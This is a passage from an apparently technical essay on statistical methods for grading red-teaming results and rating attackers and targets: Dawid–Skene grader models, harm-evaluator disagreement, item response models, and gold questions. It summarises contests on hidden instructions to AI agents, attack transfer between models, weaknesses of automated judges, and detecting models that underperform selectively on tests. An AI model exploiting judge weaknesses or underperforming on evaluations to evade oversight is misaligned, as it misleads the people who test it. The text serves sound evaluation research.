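The calculation needs at least three graders, because two graders have only one agreement rate, which isn't enough to work out both their accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to just two graders, both language models, and used 400 human-labelled examples to set the starting values. We also have to assume that graders are usually right. If Fiona were right 10% of the time and the others 40%, all three agreement rates would be the same as if she were right 90% of the time and the others 60%.

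It also needs a lot of shared conversations. With 1,000, an agreement rate near 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so George and Hana's 52% could easily be chance. Few programmes have that many conversations graded three times. Graders don't all have to see every conversation, since the method can leave missing verdicts out of the product. But the reason the verdicts are missing matters, as it does when experts see only appeals.

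### Shared mistakes and interested attackers

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that graders make their mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose instead that George and Hana have misread the rule in the same way and always give the same verdict. Each is still right 60% of the time and agrees with Fiona 58% of the time. The same calculation now gives an estimated accuracy of 100% for George and Hana and 58% for Fiona. Fiona is the best of the three graders but looks like the worst, and collecting more conversations won't correct the error.

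Red-teaming graders seem likely to misread instructions in the same way. *STAR* asked graders to explain their ratings and found that some disagreements came from different interpretations of the instructions. Graders differed on whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke the rule, and some blamed the attacker when an AI model behaved well at first and later produced something harmful. If most graders on a project misread such a rule in the same way, the statistical model will rate the few who read it correctly as unreliable.

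Attackers who grade their own work pose a different problem. Attackers in prize contests earn more by claiming success, unlike Anthropic's, who were paid by the task or by the hour. The model can correct for a tendency to exaggerate if it is constant. For example, if an attacker claims success for 98% of their real successes but also for 60% of their failures, the model can learn that their claim multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.6. It needs other graders to estimate this, because attackers normally rate only their own conversations.

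Paying attackers for success also gives them a reason to look for conversations that seem harmful but aren't. An attacker may sincerely believe that a convincing but useless set of instructions works, and a reviewer may believe it too, in which case their errors coincide in the conversations that earn money.

### Hard conversations and new graders

The original model assumes that a grader is equally likely to recognise any success, however subtle. Some later versions instead give each conversation its own difficulty, so that everyone's accuracy drops towards 50% on the hardest ones. Suppose the conversation that divided Fiona from George and Hana was hard enough to reduce her accuracy to 60% and theirs to 52%. The same three verdicts would then put the probability of success at 41% instead of 68%. A split vote is a sign of difficulty, so the original model is probably too confident in such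 cases.

Other extensions help with new graders. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the EM algorithm often produces error rates of exactly 0% or 100%. If a newcomer has recognised all four successes they have seen, the algorithm will estimate that they never miss one, and a single "no" from them will rule out success whatever the other graders say. Pullin and colleagues' software avoids this with a Bayesian version that adds about eight imaginary verdicts for each possible true answer, 60% of them correct. The newcomer's estimated recognition rate becomes (4.8 + 4) ÷ (8 + 4), or 73%.

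A hierarchical version goes further and estimates the starting point from the crowd, so it shrinks each grader's error rates towards the group's.

None of these refinements can repair a shared misreading. Nor do they help when there is no single true answer to estimate.

### When graders disagree for good reasons

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that practitioners determine what counts as harm through their choice of prompts, categories and metrics, and that harm is therefore not a fixed property that graders detect more or less accurately. If they are right, a grader who disagrees with the majority may be applying a different but legitimate standard, and the Dawid–Skene model would count that disagreement as error.

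*STAR* tried to use such disagreement. In January 2024, its 225 red teamers produced 8,360 conversations with one of Google's models. Two graders rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and explained their ratings in writing. If the ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, fact-checkers judged those about public affairs, and members of a demographic group normally judged attacks on that group.

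To test the last of these choices, the researchers also gave some conversations to people outside the targeted group. Group members judged the rule broken in 45% of cases. The figure for outsiders is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its results table, which fits better with the rates reported for each type of content. The gap came mainly from hate speech (50% against 41%), while the difference for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be chance. Most conversations went to only one kind of grader, so part of the gap may come from differences in the conversations each kind saw.

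The written reasons suggest that group members and outsiders noticed different things. Group members more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the model failed to challenge something offensive the user had said. The result of a majority vote would depend mostly on how many of each the programme had hired.

The researchers found that arbitrators usually weighed both explanations carefully. But the researchers had no independent answers to compare the arbitrators' decisions with, so nobody knows whether arbitration made the grades more accurate. A Dawid–Skene analysis also should not treat an arbitrator as an independent third grader, because the arbitrator has read both explanations.

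A programme that pays for successful attacks still has to decide whether to pay for each attempt. *STAR* makes a similar point when it says that red teaming has to end in clear safety recommendations. But a programme can keep every rating and still make decisions, using different thresholds for different decisions. It might pay for any attack that is more likely than not to have succeeded. If missing a real failure is twenty times as bad as investigating an attack, it should also investigate every attack with more than a 5% chance of having succeeded.

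If estimated error rates determine pay, two attackers could each get one yes and two noes, and only one would be paid, because Fiona happened to grade that attacker's conversation. This may be the most accurate decision available, but it is hard to defend to the attacker who wasn't paid. An arbitrator's written reasons at least give a rejected attacker something to dispute.

### Eight evaluators, one set of answers

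Definitions of harm also vary between automated evaluators. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, of which only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. They then had eight evaluators from this literature judge the same outputs from two older models, Llama 2 and Llama 3.

For one of two automated attack methods, the study's first author also labelled all 1,040 responses and counted 48 as successes. Attack success rates based on the evaluators' judgments ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% per model, compared with 4.2% and 5.0% based on the human labels. The published counts for four of the evaluators allow a comparison of their errors.

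| Evaluator | Missed successes (of 48) | False successes (of 992) | Agreement with human labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 96.7% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 97.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 97.4% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 92.3% | 0.21 |
| Always answering no | 48 | 0 | 95.4% | 0.00 |

A grader that always answered no would agree with the human labels more often than OpenAI's moderation tool did, so raw agreement is misleading when successes are rare. Kappa corrects for this but doesn't show whether a grader tends to miss successes or report false ones. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier have fairly similar kappas, but a developer looking for failures would much prefer the one that missed three successes to the one that missed 21. A language model that answered yes or no according to stated criteria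 matched the human labels best, at 0.81.

The choice of evaluator could reverse a comparison between the models. The human labels showed little difference between them. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), although that gap was not significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), and that gap was significant. That tool scored responses without the request and often flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Larger differences were less likely to reverse. All eight evaluators rated the other attack method as far more effective, though their estimates of the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

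Wan and colleagues trace some of the disagreement to two different questions, whether the model did what the attacker asked and whether the result could hurt anyone. In one example, a model asked for fake news writes an obvious joke about a pizza-powered car and adds that it is false. A search for refusal phrases counts this as a success because the model didn't refuse, but a person may well consider it harmless. Even the human labels combined the two questions. A response about hacking or weapons counted as a success if it gave steps, whether or not they would work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm.

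The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When a language model rated responses from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if a 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3% if only a 5 did.

These evaluators would violate the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model. Misinformation accounted for 23 of the 35 successes that OpenAI's tool missed and at least 14 of the 21 that the HarmBench classifier missed, so their errors were probably not independent. Difficulty was also very uneven. All eight evaluators gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and the remaining 112 contained 39 of the 48 successes. A programme could have covered 81% of the successes by having people read only the disputed 11% of responses. All of these figures treat one person's labels as correct, though the researchers describe those labels as a reference point, not the truth.

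### What calibration did to NIST's verdicts

Graders can struggle even when the harm is not politically contested. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes NIST's pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. Red teamers tried to make the applications reveal the plots of television series, recommend food that broke a user's dietary restrictions or state false travel information. NIST chose spoilers as a harmless stand-in for information that a system should protect.

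In the pilot reported by NIST (2025), graders had reference material and decided whether each application had broken its rules. Four graders made 964 risk assessments across red teaming and the pilot's other tests. The report's counts differ greatly before and after what NIST calls calibration.

| Did the application break its rules? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
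| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | none listed |
| Question not reached | 223 | none listed |

Graders answered the question 741 times, and in 15% of those answers they could not decide. When they did decide, they said yes 29% of the time before calibration and 18% after.

In NIST's plan, calibration meant discussion among graders, whereas in statistics it often means adjusting numerical scores to match known results. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, say that graders would meet regularly to discuss difficult cases and settle discrepancies by consensus in a formal review. Where they could not agree, the programme would record their different answers separately rather than combine them by majority vote or with a statistical model.

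If the pilot followed this plan, the number of yes verdicts could have fallen for at least two reasons. The counts before calibration are individual verdicts, and those afterwards are presumably one agreed verdict per conversation. If two graders read each conversation, the 49 agreed yeses account for at most 98 of the original 185. Reviewers must have overruled at least 87 others or left them unresolved. If they overruled most of these, graders had been too quick to see violations. If they left most unresolved, the calibrated counts omit many of the hardest cases, and the 18% covers only conversations on which people could agree. The totals don't show which explanation is right, and neither would establish that the agreed verdicts were correct.

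### When the grader is a language model

Several language models can cheaply grade every conversation, which removes the shortage of overlapping verdicts that makes human graders hard to compare. But five runs of one model are closer to one grader's opinion repeated than to five independent opinions. Different models may also share mistakes, especially if their prompts contain the same questionable definition of harm. The Dawid–Skene model would then give high reliability estimates to the models that make the same mistakes, as it did for George and Hana.

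Developers can instead adjust a model grader to match people. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) did this for the quality of AI conversations. They had a model assess features such as conciseness and citation quality, then combined its assessments to predict how satisfied human judges would be on a scale from 1 to 4. The typical error was less than 0.5 points, half that of the unadjusted model. A grader adjusted this way would also reproduce its human judges' mistakes. Satisfaction with a conversation may also be easier to predict than whether an attack has succeeded.

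Checking a model grader takes many human labels because successes are rare. Wan and colleagues' 1,040 labels included only 48 successes. Llama Guard 3 recognised 45 of them, or 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 83% to 98%. This result may not hold for a different version of the evaluator or a different prompt, so Wan and colleagues recommend reporting the evaluator version, prompt and cutoff.

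Attackers can learn a model grader's weaknesses faster than a human panel's, because they get immediate rulings and can submit more of whatever the AI judges accept. Appeals to a human expert can correct wrongful rejections, but an attacker who is paid for a failed attack has no reason to appeal. To catch these false successes, the organisers also have to send a random sample of accepted submissions to human reviewers.

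## Can attackers and targets be placed on one scale?

The Dawid–Skene model can't rate attackers, because it compares people through their verdicts on the same items, and no two attackers make the same attempt. An attempt also has no hidden right answer, so a skilled person who fails against a robust AI model hasn't made the kind of error a grader makes by misreading a conversation.

Attackers can share targets, though, and some targets are harder than others. Schools have a similar problem when pupils sit different exam papers, since 60% on a hard paper may reflect more knowledge than 70% on an easy one. Test designers handle this with item response models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that these models put a person's ability and a question's difficulty on a common scale. In red teaming, the attacker corresponds to the pupil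 and the target to the question.

### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model bears the name of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A person whose ability equals the target's difficulty succeeds half the time. Each further point of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, whatever the target.

Suppose Ivan and Julia each succeed in half of their attempts, but Ivan attacks a target of difficulty 1 and Julia attacks one of difficulty −1. Under the Rasch model, Ivan's ability is 1 and Julia's is −1, and the model uses these values to predict how each would do against other targets.

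| | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivan (ability 1) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Julia (ability −1) | 50% | 27% | 12% |

The mixed-effects model that Ganguli and colleagues fitted to data from Anthropic's crowd is similar to the Rasch model. Its worker intercepts correspond to abilities, and its terms for model size and protection correspond to difficulties. The Rasch model differs mainly in that it predicts a yes-or-no result and gives every target its own difficulty.

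A common extension adds a discrimination parameter, which multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty. On a target of difficulty 0 with a discrimination of 2, Ivan would succeed 88% of the time and Julia 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, they would succeed 62% and 38% of the time. A target would have high discrimination if anyone who knew a certain method could break it, and low discrimination if it failed more or less at random.

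Data on AI safety tests favour the extension. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) treated 192 language models as the test-takers and more than 5,000 prompts from eight benchmarks as the questions. A safe or truthful response usually counted as correct. Discrimination varied about tenfold within each benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the Rasch model's assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the extended model for the same reason.

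Estimating the extra parameter takes many test-takers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided their models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On one benchmark, the 25 prompts that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Shrinking the estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. A programme with a few dozen red teamers would probably do better to start with the Rasch model, even though its assumption is likely to be wrong.

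Two more parameters can set a floor and a ceiling on the chance of success. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) used them to account for lucky guesses and for questions that even the best test-takers sometimes get wrong. In red teaming, they could represent the judge's mistakes. If a judge recognises 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures, the chance that an attempt is recorded as a success is 0.05 + 0.85 × P, where P is the true chance of success. Even an attacker with no chance of succeeding would therefore have an expected recorded success rate of 5%. Auditing the judge is a safer way to measure these two error rates than inferring them from attackers' results. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, by a standard criterion, a floor improved the fit on only one benchmark and adding a ceiling as well improved it on none.

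### Comparing people who never attacked the same target

The example assumed that we knew how difficult the targets were. In practice, a programme has to estimate the targets' difficulty and people's ability from the same results, so it needs some targets that more than one person has attempted.

Suppose Karim succeeds 73% of the time on target A and 50% on target B, while Lena succeeds 27% of the time on B and 50% on C. The Rasch model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These are about 1 for 73%, 0 for 50% and −1 for 27%. Karim's log-odds on B are one point higher than Lena's, so his ability is one point higher. Karim's results put B one point above A in difficulty, and Lena's put it one point above C. A and C are therefore equally difficult, and Karim should succeed on C about 73% of the time, although he has never tried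 it. Without the results on B, we could not compare Karim's 73% on A with Lena's 50% on C.

Software does this for everyone at once by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make all the recorded results most likely. The results determine only the differences between these values, because adding five points to every ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose a zero point. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a contest in which AI models write mathematics problems for one another, gave one reference model a fixed rating of 1500. If a red-teaming programme instead set the average ability of each month's crowd to zero, a score of 0.5 in June could reflect a quite different ability from a score of 0.5 in September.

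Anchor tasks, which are targets that stay the same and appear in every round, solve this problem by linking each new group of people and targets to the earlier ones. To keep an anchor the same, the programme has to keep an old version of the model running, with the same brief, time limit and judge. Anchors also become less useful as people discuss them, so the programme needs several and has to retire them gradually.

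Failed attempts matter as much as successful ones when estimating an attacker's skill. In the 2026 contest on hidden instructions to AI agents, participants submitted only a quarter of their attempts for judging, so the success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. A programme that stored only submissions would overrate people who submit nothing until they are sure. Even with a full log, counting unsubmitted attempts as failures assumes that attackers can recognise their own successes.

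An attempt gives the most information about a person's ability when its chance of success is near 50%. Suppose two people's abilities are one point apart. On a target where they succeed 38% and 62% of the time, about 60 attempts from each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On a hard target, the same one-point gap gives success rates of 1.8% and 4.9%, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes around 550 attempts from each.

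Computerised exams use this by choosing each question based on the answers so far. With this method, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recovered the full scores on several benchmarks from about ten prompts per model, at 1% to 3% of the cost. A programme could likewise give a newcomer targets near their estimated level, but it would first need to measure the difficulty of those targets from other people's attempts.

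### Uneven assignments

If everyone attacks every target equally often, the Rasch model ranks people in exactly the same order as their success rates. In defensive security, *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven AI agents 250 software projects with planted vulnerabilities to find and repair. Every agent tried every task four times. The paper reports that the abilities estimated with a Rasch model followed the agents' success rates, which ranged from 42% to 67%.

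A programme that only needed a ranking could have used the averages alone, but the fit also described the tasks. It placed the difficulty of 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, with an interval of 48 to 78. It predicted that the four best agents would succeed 77% of the time on a task of median difficulty, compared with 42% for the weakest group.

Averages become misleading when people attack different targets. Kang (2026) simulated this in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* by inventing systems with known abilities, hiding some of their results, and checking how well two methods recovered the true order. Kang measured recovery by rank correlation, where 1 means the method recovered the order perfectly.

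| Simulated field | Share of pairs tested | Gap between easiest and hardest task | Simple averages | Item response model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 100% | 1.6 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Clinical trials | 65% | 2.5 points | 0.92 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.5 points | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Security products | 67% | 3.5 points | 0.81 | 1.00 |

These simulations favor the item response model because Kang generated the results from the same kind of model that he then fitted, with between 200 and 1,000 trials for every pair that was not hidden. He also chose the gaps so that an average would be misleading, for instance by testing a mediocre security product only against easy attacks. Data from real red teamers are much sparser. The 2026 contest had more than 400 combinations of model and scenario, and the average participant made little more than one attempt per combination.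 Kang required each system to have results on at least two tasks and each task to have results from at least three systems, which is a bare minimum for linking them.

A programme can estimate fewer difficulties by treating each target's difficulty as the sum of a part for the model and a part for the behaviour. The contest would then need about 50 estimates instead of more than 400. This assumes that the same behaviours are hard on every model, which isn't quite true. Across the whole contest, attacks succeeded more often against agents that used software tools than against agents that operated a computer screen (4.8% compared with 3.1%). On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the order was reversed, with 8.9% for tools and 16.2% for screens.

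Self-selection is harder to correct. The Rasch model adjusts for the difficulty of the targets people choose, but not for their reasons for choosing them. If Julia attacks a target only when she has a good idea for it, her results will overstate how well she would do on assigned targets. The contest's organisers reduced this problem a little by hiding the models' names and giving each participant an effectively random default, though people could switch freely. Crossed assignment, in which the programme has many people attack the same targets, would remove the problem.

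### Repeated tries

An attacker with a 3% chance of success per try will probably succeed if they can try often enough. If the tries are independent and each has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 78% for 50 tries at 3%. Anyone comparing attackers therefore needs to know whether a "success" means succeeding on a single try or at least once in many tries.

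Published comparisons have mixed the effect of an attack with the effect of extra tries. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines a study that reported success rates of 89% for one automated attack and 31% for another. The 89% came from generating 392 answers to each request and keeping the most promising, while the 31% came from a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives at least one success 98% of the time. The paper also reports a test that sent 160 requests to an older model 50 times each, with no attack and with the model set to answer unusually randomly. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests, close to the 88% that another study had reported for its best attack on that model.

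If a programme has stored only the final result and the number of tries, it can reverse the formula to find the chance of success per try. Suppose Karim breaks 78% of his targets within 50 tries each, and Lena breaks 40% of hers within ten. Karim's chance per try is 3%. Lena's is 1 − 0.6^(1/10), or 5%, so she is more effective per try.

This correction assumes that every target has the same chance of breaking on each try. Suppose half of Karim's targets break on 6% of tries and the other half never break. His average chance is still 3%, but after 50 tries at each target he would have broken only about 48% of them. The same effect appears in *CWE-bench*, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67% of its attempts. If its chance had been the same on every task, four attempts at each would have solved about 99% of tasks, but they solved 79%.

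Fitting a difficulty for each target deals with most of this, but *CWE-bench* also contains a result that the Rasch model can't easily explain. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64% of attempts and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 58%, yet DeepSeek's model solved slightly more tasks at least once (73.6% against 72.8%). In the Rasch model, the attacker with the higher ability has the better chance on every task, so it should also solve more tasks at least once in four attempts. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues attribute the difference to consistency. Astra solved 138 tasks on all four attempts and had mixed results on only 44, compared with 92 for DeepSeek's model. A red-teaming programme might have both kinds of attacker, and its preference depends on whether it values a dependable method or a wide range of findings.

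People also stop when they succeed, especially in contests that count one success per target. Someone with a 50% chance per try who stops at the first success will have a success rate of 100% on half of their targets, 50% on a quarter, and so on. These rates average 69%. Dividing all of the person's successes by all of their tries gives the correct 50%, if the log includes every try.

### Learning, reused tricks and patches

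The Rasch model gives each person a single ability, but people improve with practice. If success rates on an unchanged target rise from 27% to 50% in a month, the attackers may have gained a point of ability, or the target may have lost a point of difficulty, for example because someone has posted a working attack on a public forum. The results fit both explanations equally well, but newcomers can help to separate them. If people who join in the second month start at 27%, the veterans have probably learned something. If they start at 50%, the target has become easier for everyone. This comparison works only if the newcomers are about as able as the veterans were when they started.

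Estimating a separate ability for each month, or adding a term for experience, would account for learning but leave fewer attempts per estimate. In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against each model mostly rose in proportion to attempts. Against several models, successes rose faster between roughly the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and begun to reuse it.

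Reusing attacks also violates the Rasch model's assumption that results are independent once ability and difficulty are known. The contest's largest family of near-identical attacks contained 63 successes, all from one person. The model would treat them as 63 separate pieces of evidence about that person's ability, but they are closer to one good idea applied 63 times. The ability estimate would be too high if the idea was a lucky find, and its margin of error would be too narrow either way. A programme can reduce the problem by counting each strategy once per person, if it can tell which attacks share a strategy.

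Developers also patch their models during a programme. If a patch cuts the crowd's success rate from 30% to 10%, difficulty has risen by about 1.35 points. If nobody records the change, people who joined after the patch will look 1.35 points less able than they are. Analysts can correct for this by treating the patched version as a new target and linking it to the old one through people who attacked both. A model added partway through needs the same treatment. In the 2026 contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was added at the start of the second main wave, so the raw success rate against it reflects a different set of scenarios and attackers who already had some practice.

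### One ability or several

Even a stable red teamer may be good at one kind of attack and poor at another. The AI models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested did not fit a single scale of safety. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation in their benchmark scores, and three explained 77%. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to how truthful it was (correlation 0.01). In *CWE-bench*, no agent led in all ten classes of vulnerability, and each of the four best led in at least one.

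It is unknown whether human attackers divide in the same way, but it seems likely. Dziemian and colleagues ranked attack strategies separately for agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a screen, and the top three strategies overlapped in only one case. An attacker who is skilled against coding agents may therefore have to learn new strategies for other kinds of agents.

Multidimensional item response models give each person several abilities and each target several difficulties, so they need more data. The less active participants in that contest have only about 26 recorded attempts per type of agent. A sensible compromise is to estimate an overall ability for each person and use shrinkage again, letting that ability differ by domain only as far as the data support.

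A simpler check is to look for people whose results don't fit a single scale. Test designers calculate a person-fit statistic, which is low when someone fails easy questions and passes hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used one to find AI models they had told to be extra cautious on only part of a test. It caught at least 80% of these models while wrongly flagging 10% of ordinary ones. In a red-teaming programme, someone's results could fit poorly because they specialise in certain attacks, borrowed an attack from someone else or were scored by a faulty judge, so a poor fit would only be a reason to read that person's conversations.

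### Attacks as test questions

The roles can also be reversed, so that the attacks are the questions and the AI models are the test-takers. A model passes if it resists the attack, and the red teamer sets the exam. This avoids the problem that attackers have no items in common, because a programme can run every attack against the same set of models and record a result for each pair.

The Rasch formula still applies, with the model's robustness as the ability and the attack's strength as the difficulty. A red teamer's score could be the average strength of their attacks.

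*MathDuels* does this for mathematics. Nineteen AI models each wrote 30 problems and tried to solve everyone else's. After a checking model removed 11 faulty problems, Xu and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to about 10,000 results and rated each author by the average difficulty of its problems. Solving and writing were partly separate skills. xAI's Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver and the worst author, while the weakest solver, a version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash with little time to reason, ranked eighth as an author. *The Token Games* (2026), in which AI models set puzzles for one another, also rates solving and proposing separately.

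An author can seem highly skilled by writing nonsensical problems that nobody can answer. *MathDuels* removes such problems, and if an author's own answer to a valid problem is wrong, it limits how much that problem can add to the author's rating. Red teaming has a similar flaw. If a request is harmless, every model will comply with it, so it will look like an extremely strong attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found this flaw in a published set of supposedly forbidden requests. Of the ten about political activities, only one clearly broke the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

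A measure called AdvScore uses people to filter out bad questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, wanted trivia questions that skilled people could answer and AI models could not. They fitted the two-parameter model to the answers of people and models together, then scored each question as

AdvScore = gap ÷ (1 + disagreement) × (1 + informativeness)

The gap is a skilled person's predicted chance of a correct answer minus a skilled model's. Disagreement measures how much the predicted chances differ among the best human players. Informativeness is a number from 0 to 1 that rises with the question's discrimination. If skilled people have an 80% chance and skilled models 50%, the gap is 0.3. With a disagreement of 0.1 and an informativeness of 0.9, the score is 0.3 ÷ 1.1 × 1.9, or about 0.52.

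The disagreement term can miss real disagreement among experts because it is calculated from the fitted curve, not the players' actual answers. If a question is so ambiguous that skill makes no difference, the curve is flat, every expert has the same predicted chance, and the measured disagreement is zero. The question still gets a low score, but only because the gap is also zero.

Sung and colleagues used the scores to award question writers prizes totalling $1,100 in gift cards. But much of the quality control happened before scoring. Crowdworkers had often written ambiguous questions in early trials, so the researchers recruited experienced trivia writers instead. Only 182 of 399 questions remained after editors and players had raised objections. In red teaming, experts would take the place of the human players, confirming that a behaviour is forbidden and that the model's answer is harmful.

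These ratings also depend on which models the attacks are tested on. An older set of trivia questions was much harder for the models of 2020 than for those of four years later. A red teamer's rating would decline in the same way unless the programme kept a fixed panel of models. Because the rating is an average, someone with nine useless attacks and one that defeats the most robust model would rate below someone with ten mediocre ones, though a developer might well prefer the first person's work. The method suits attacks that consist of one fixed text. In a long conversation, the attacker responds to what the model has just written, so replaying the same messages to another model is a different and probably weaker attack.

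### Do strong attacks work everywhere?

Rating attacks on one scale makes sense only if an attack that defeats a robust model usually defeats weaker ones too. The best evidence comes from the 2026 contest. Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models in the contest and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded in 0% of runs against Opus 4.5 and 1% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in 25% to 64% against the more vulnerable models.

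This is roughly the pattern that a single scale would produce. The researchers suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses, but differences in scenario difficulty may explain part of the pattern. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main waves, whereas they broke some other models in all 37. Those 13 were presumably the easier ones, so the 44 attacks come from scenarios in which any attack is more likely to work. Participants could also adapt an attack that had succeeded on one model for use on another, which makes attacks look more general than they are. An item response model with a difficulty parameter for each scenario could separate some of these influences, but the researchers reported averages for each pair of models.

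The scale is also noisy for individual attacks. Many that had broken a model failed when the researchers reran them on that same model. Anyone rating attacks has to run each one several times, or they will mistake lucky successes for strong attacks.

The more serious difficulty for rating people is that attackers write for the model they are attacking. Someone attacking Qwen3 VL had no reason to write anything strong enough to work on Opus 4.5. If the programme rates everyone by how well their attacks transfer to other models, the people it assigned to robust models will tend to score higher, even if they are no more skilled.

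### AI attackers have a scale, but paid human attackers don't

The closest published work to a common scale for attackers and targets uses AI models on both sides. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, removed the safety training from 22 models and used them to attack 29 targets, giving more than 600 pairs. They measured both sides by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning exam, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. For a typical target, the fitted curve was

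log-odds of success = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

where success means breaking the target at least once in up to 25 tries. This looks like a Rasch model, except that ability and difficulty come from an exam instead of from the attacks themselves.

The researchers used the curve to forecast how often human red teamers would succeed, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The curve gives a success rate of about 31% against a target with the same score and about 11% against one that scores 95%. But the study tested no human attackers, and an exam score is a poor measure of red-teaming skill. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry tricks from one task to another in ways that the automated attackers did not. Exam scores were also a poor guide to the robustness of some targets. Four early Llama models were much more robust than the curve predicted, and in the 2026 contest,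 scores on a science exam had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with robustness.

No published study appears to have fitted an item response model to paid human red teamers, although suitable data exist. The 2026 contest recorded who attacked which model in which scenario, including failed attempts, and most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, so there should be plenty of overlap. The organisers gave the full dataset only to the British and American government institutes, while each AI developer received the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. Anthropic's older data are public, and its twelve model versions could serve as targets, but the workers chose their own topics, so two people who attacked the same version may have been attempting very different things.

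## What do gold questions and planted failures catch?

The statistical models described so far rate people largely by comparing them with one another, so they can miss a mistake that most of the crowd shares. Gold questions avoid this problem because staff already know the answers. Staff pick a conversation, decide whether the attack succeeded, and slip it into a grader's ordinary work. Graders who get too many of these wrong lose access to the job.

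Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, say a set of gold questions should be small, because experts have to write the answers and the programme pays workers for tasks that produce no new data. But they also say that workers should rarely see the same question twice, that the answers should be beyond dispute and evenly spread across the options, and that gold questions should look like all the others. Meeting these other requirements takes a larger and more expensive set.

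Indisputable answers are hard to find in red teaming. The three freelancers who reviewed Anthropic's transcripts in 2022 reached a kappa of only 0.55. A programme can have several experts grade each candidate conversation separately and keep only those on which they agree.

Because successful attacks are rare, it is safer to use equal numbers of successes and failures as gold questions, with a separate pass mark for each. Suppose staff instead drew 20 gold questions at random from the responses that Wan and colleagues labelled, of which fewer than 5% were successes, and required 18 correct answers. A grader who marked every attack as a failure would pass about 94% of the time.

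Figure Eight, a crowdsourcing platform that Checco and colleagues studied, shows how a programme might mix gold questions into the work. By default, each worker first took a quiz of ten gold questions, then saw one more on every page of ten tasks. Workers had to stay above 70% accuracy on the gold questions. That standard is lenient, because someone answering ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get seven or more right 17% of the time.

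### Where to set the pass mark

Suppose a programme uses 20 gold questions and requires at least 18 correct answers to pass. A grader with 90% accuracy would fail about 32% of the time, and one with 75% accuracy would pass about 9% of the time.

Repeating the test makes a good grader more likely to be dismissed. If the programme ran it every month and dismissed anyone who failed, a grader who is right 90% of the time would have about a 10% chance of still being there after six months.

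| Gold questions | Pass mark | Grader who is right 90% of the time fails | Grader who is right 75% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 32% | 9% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 23% |
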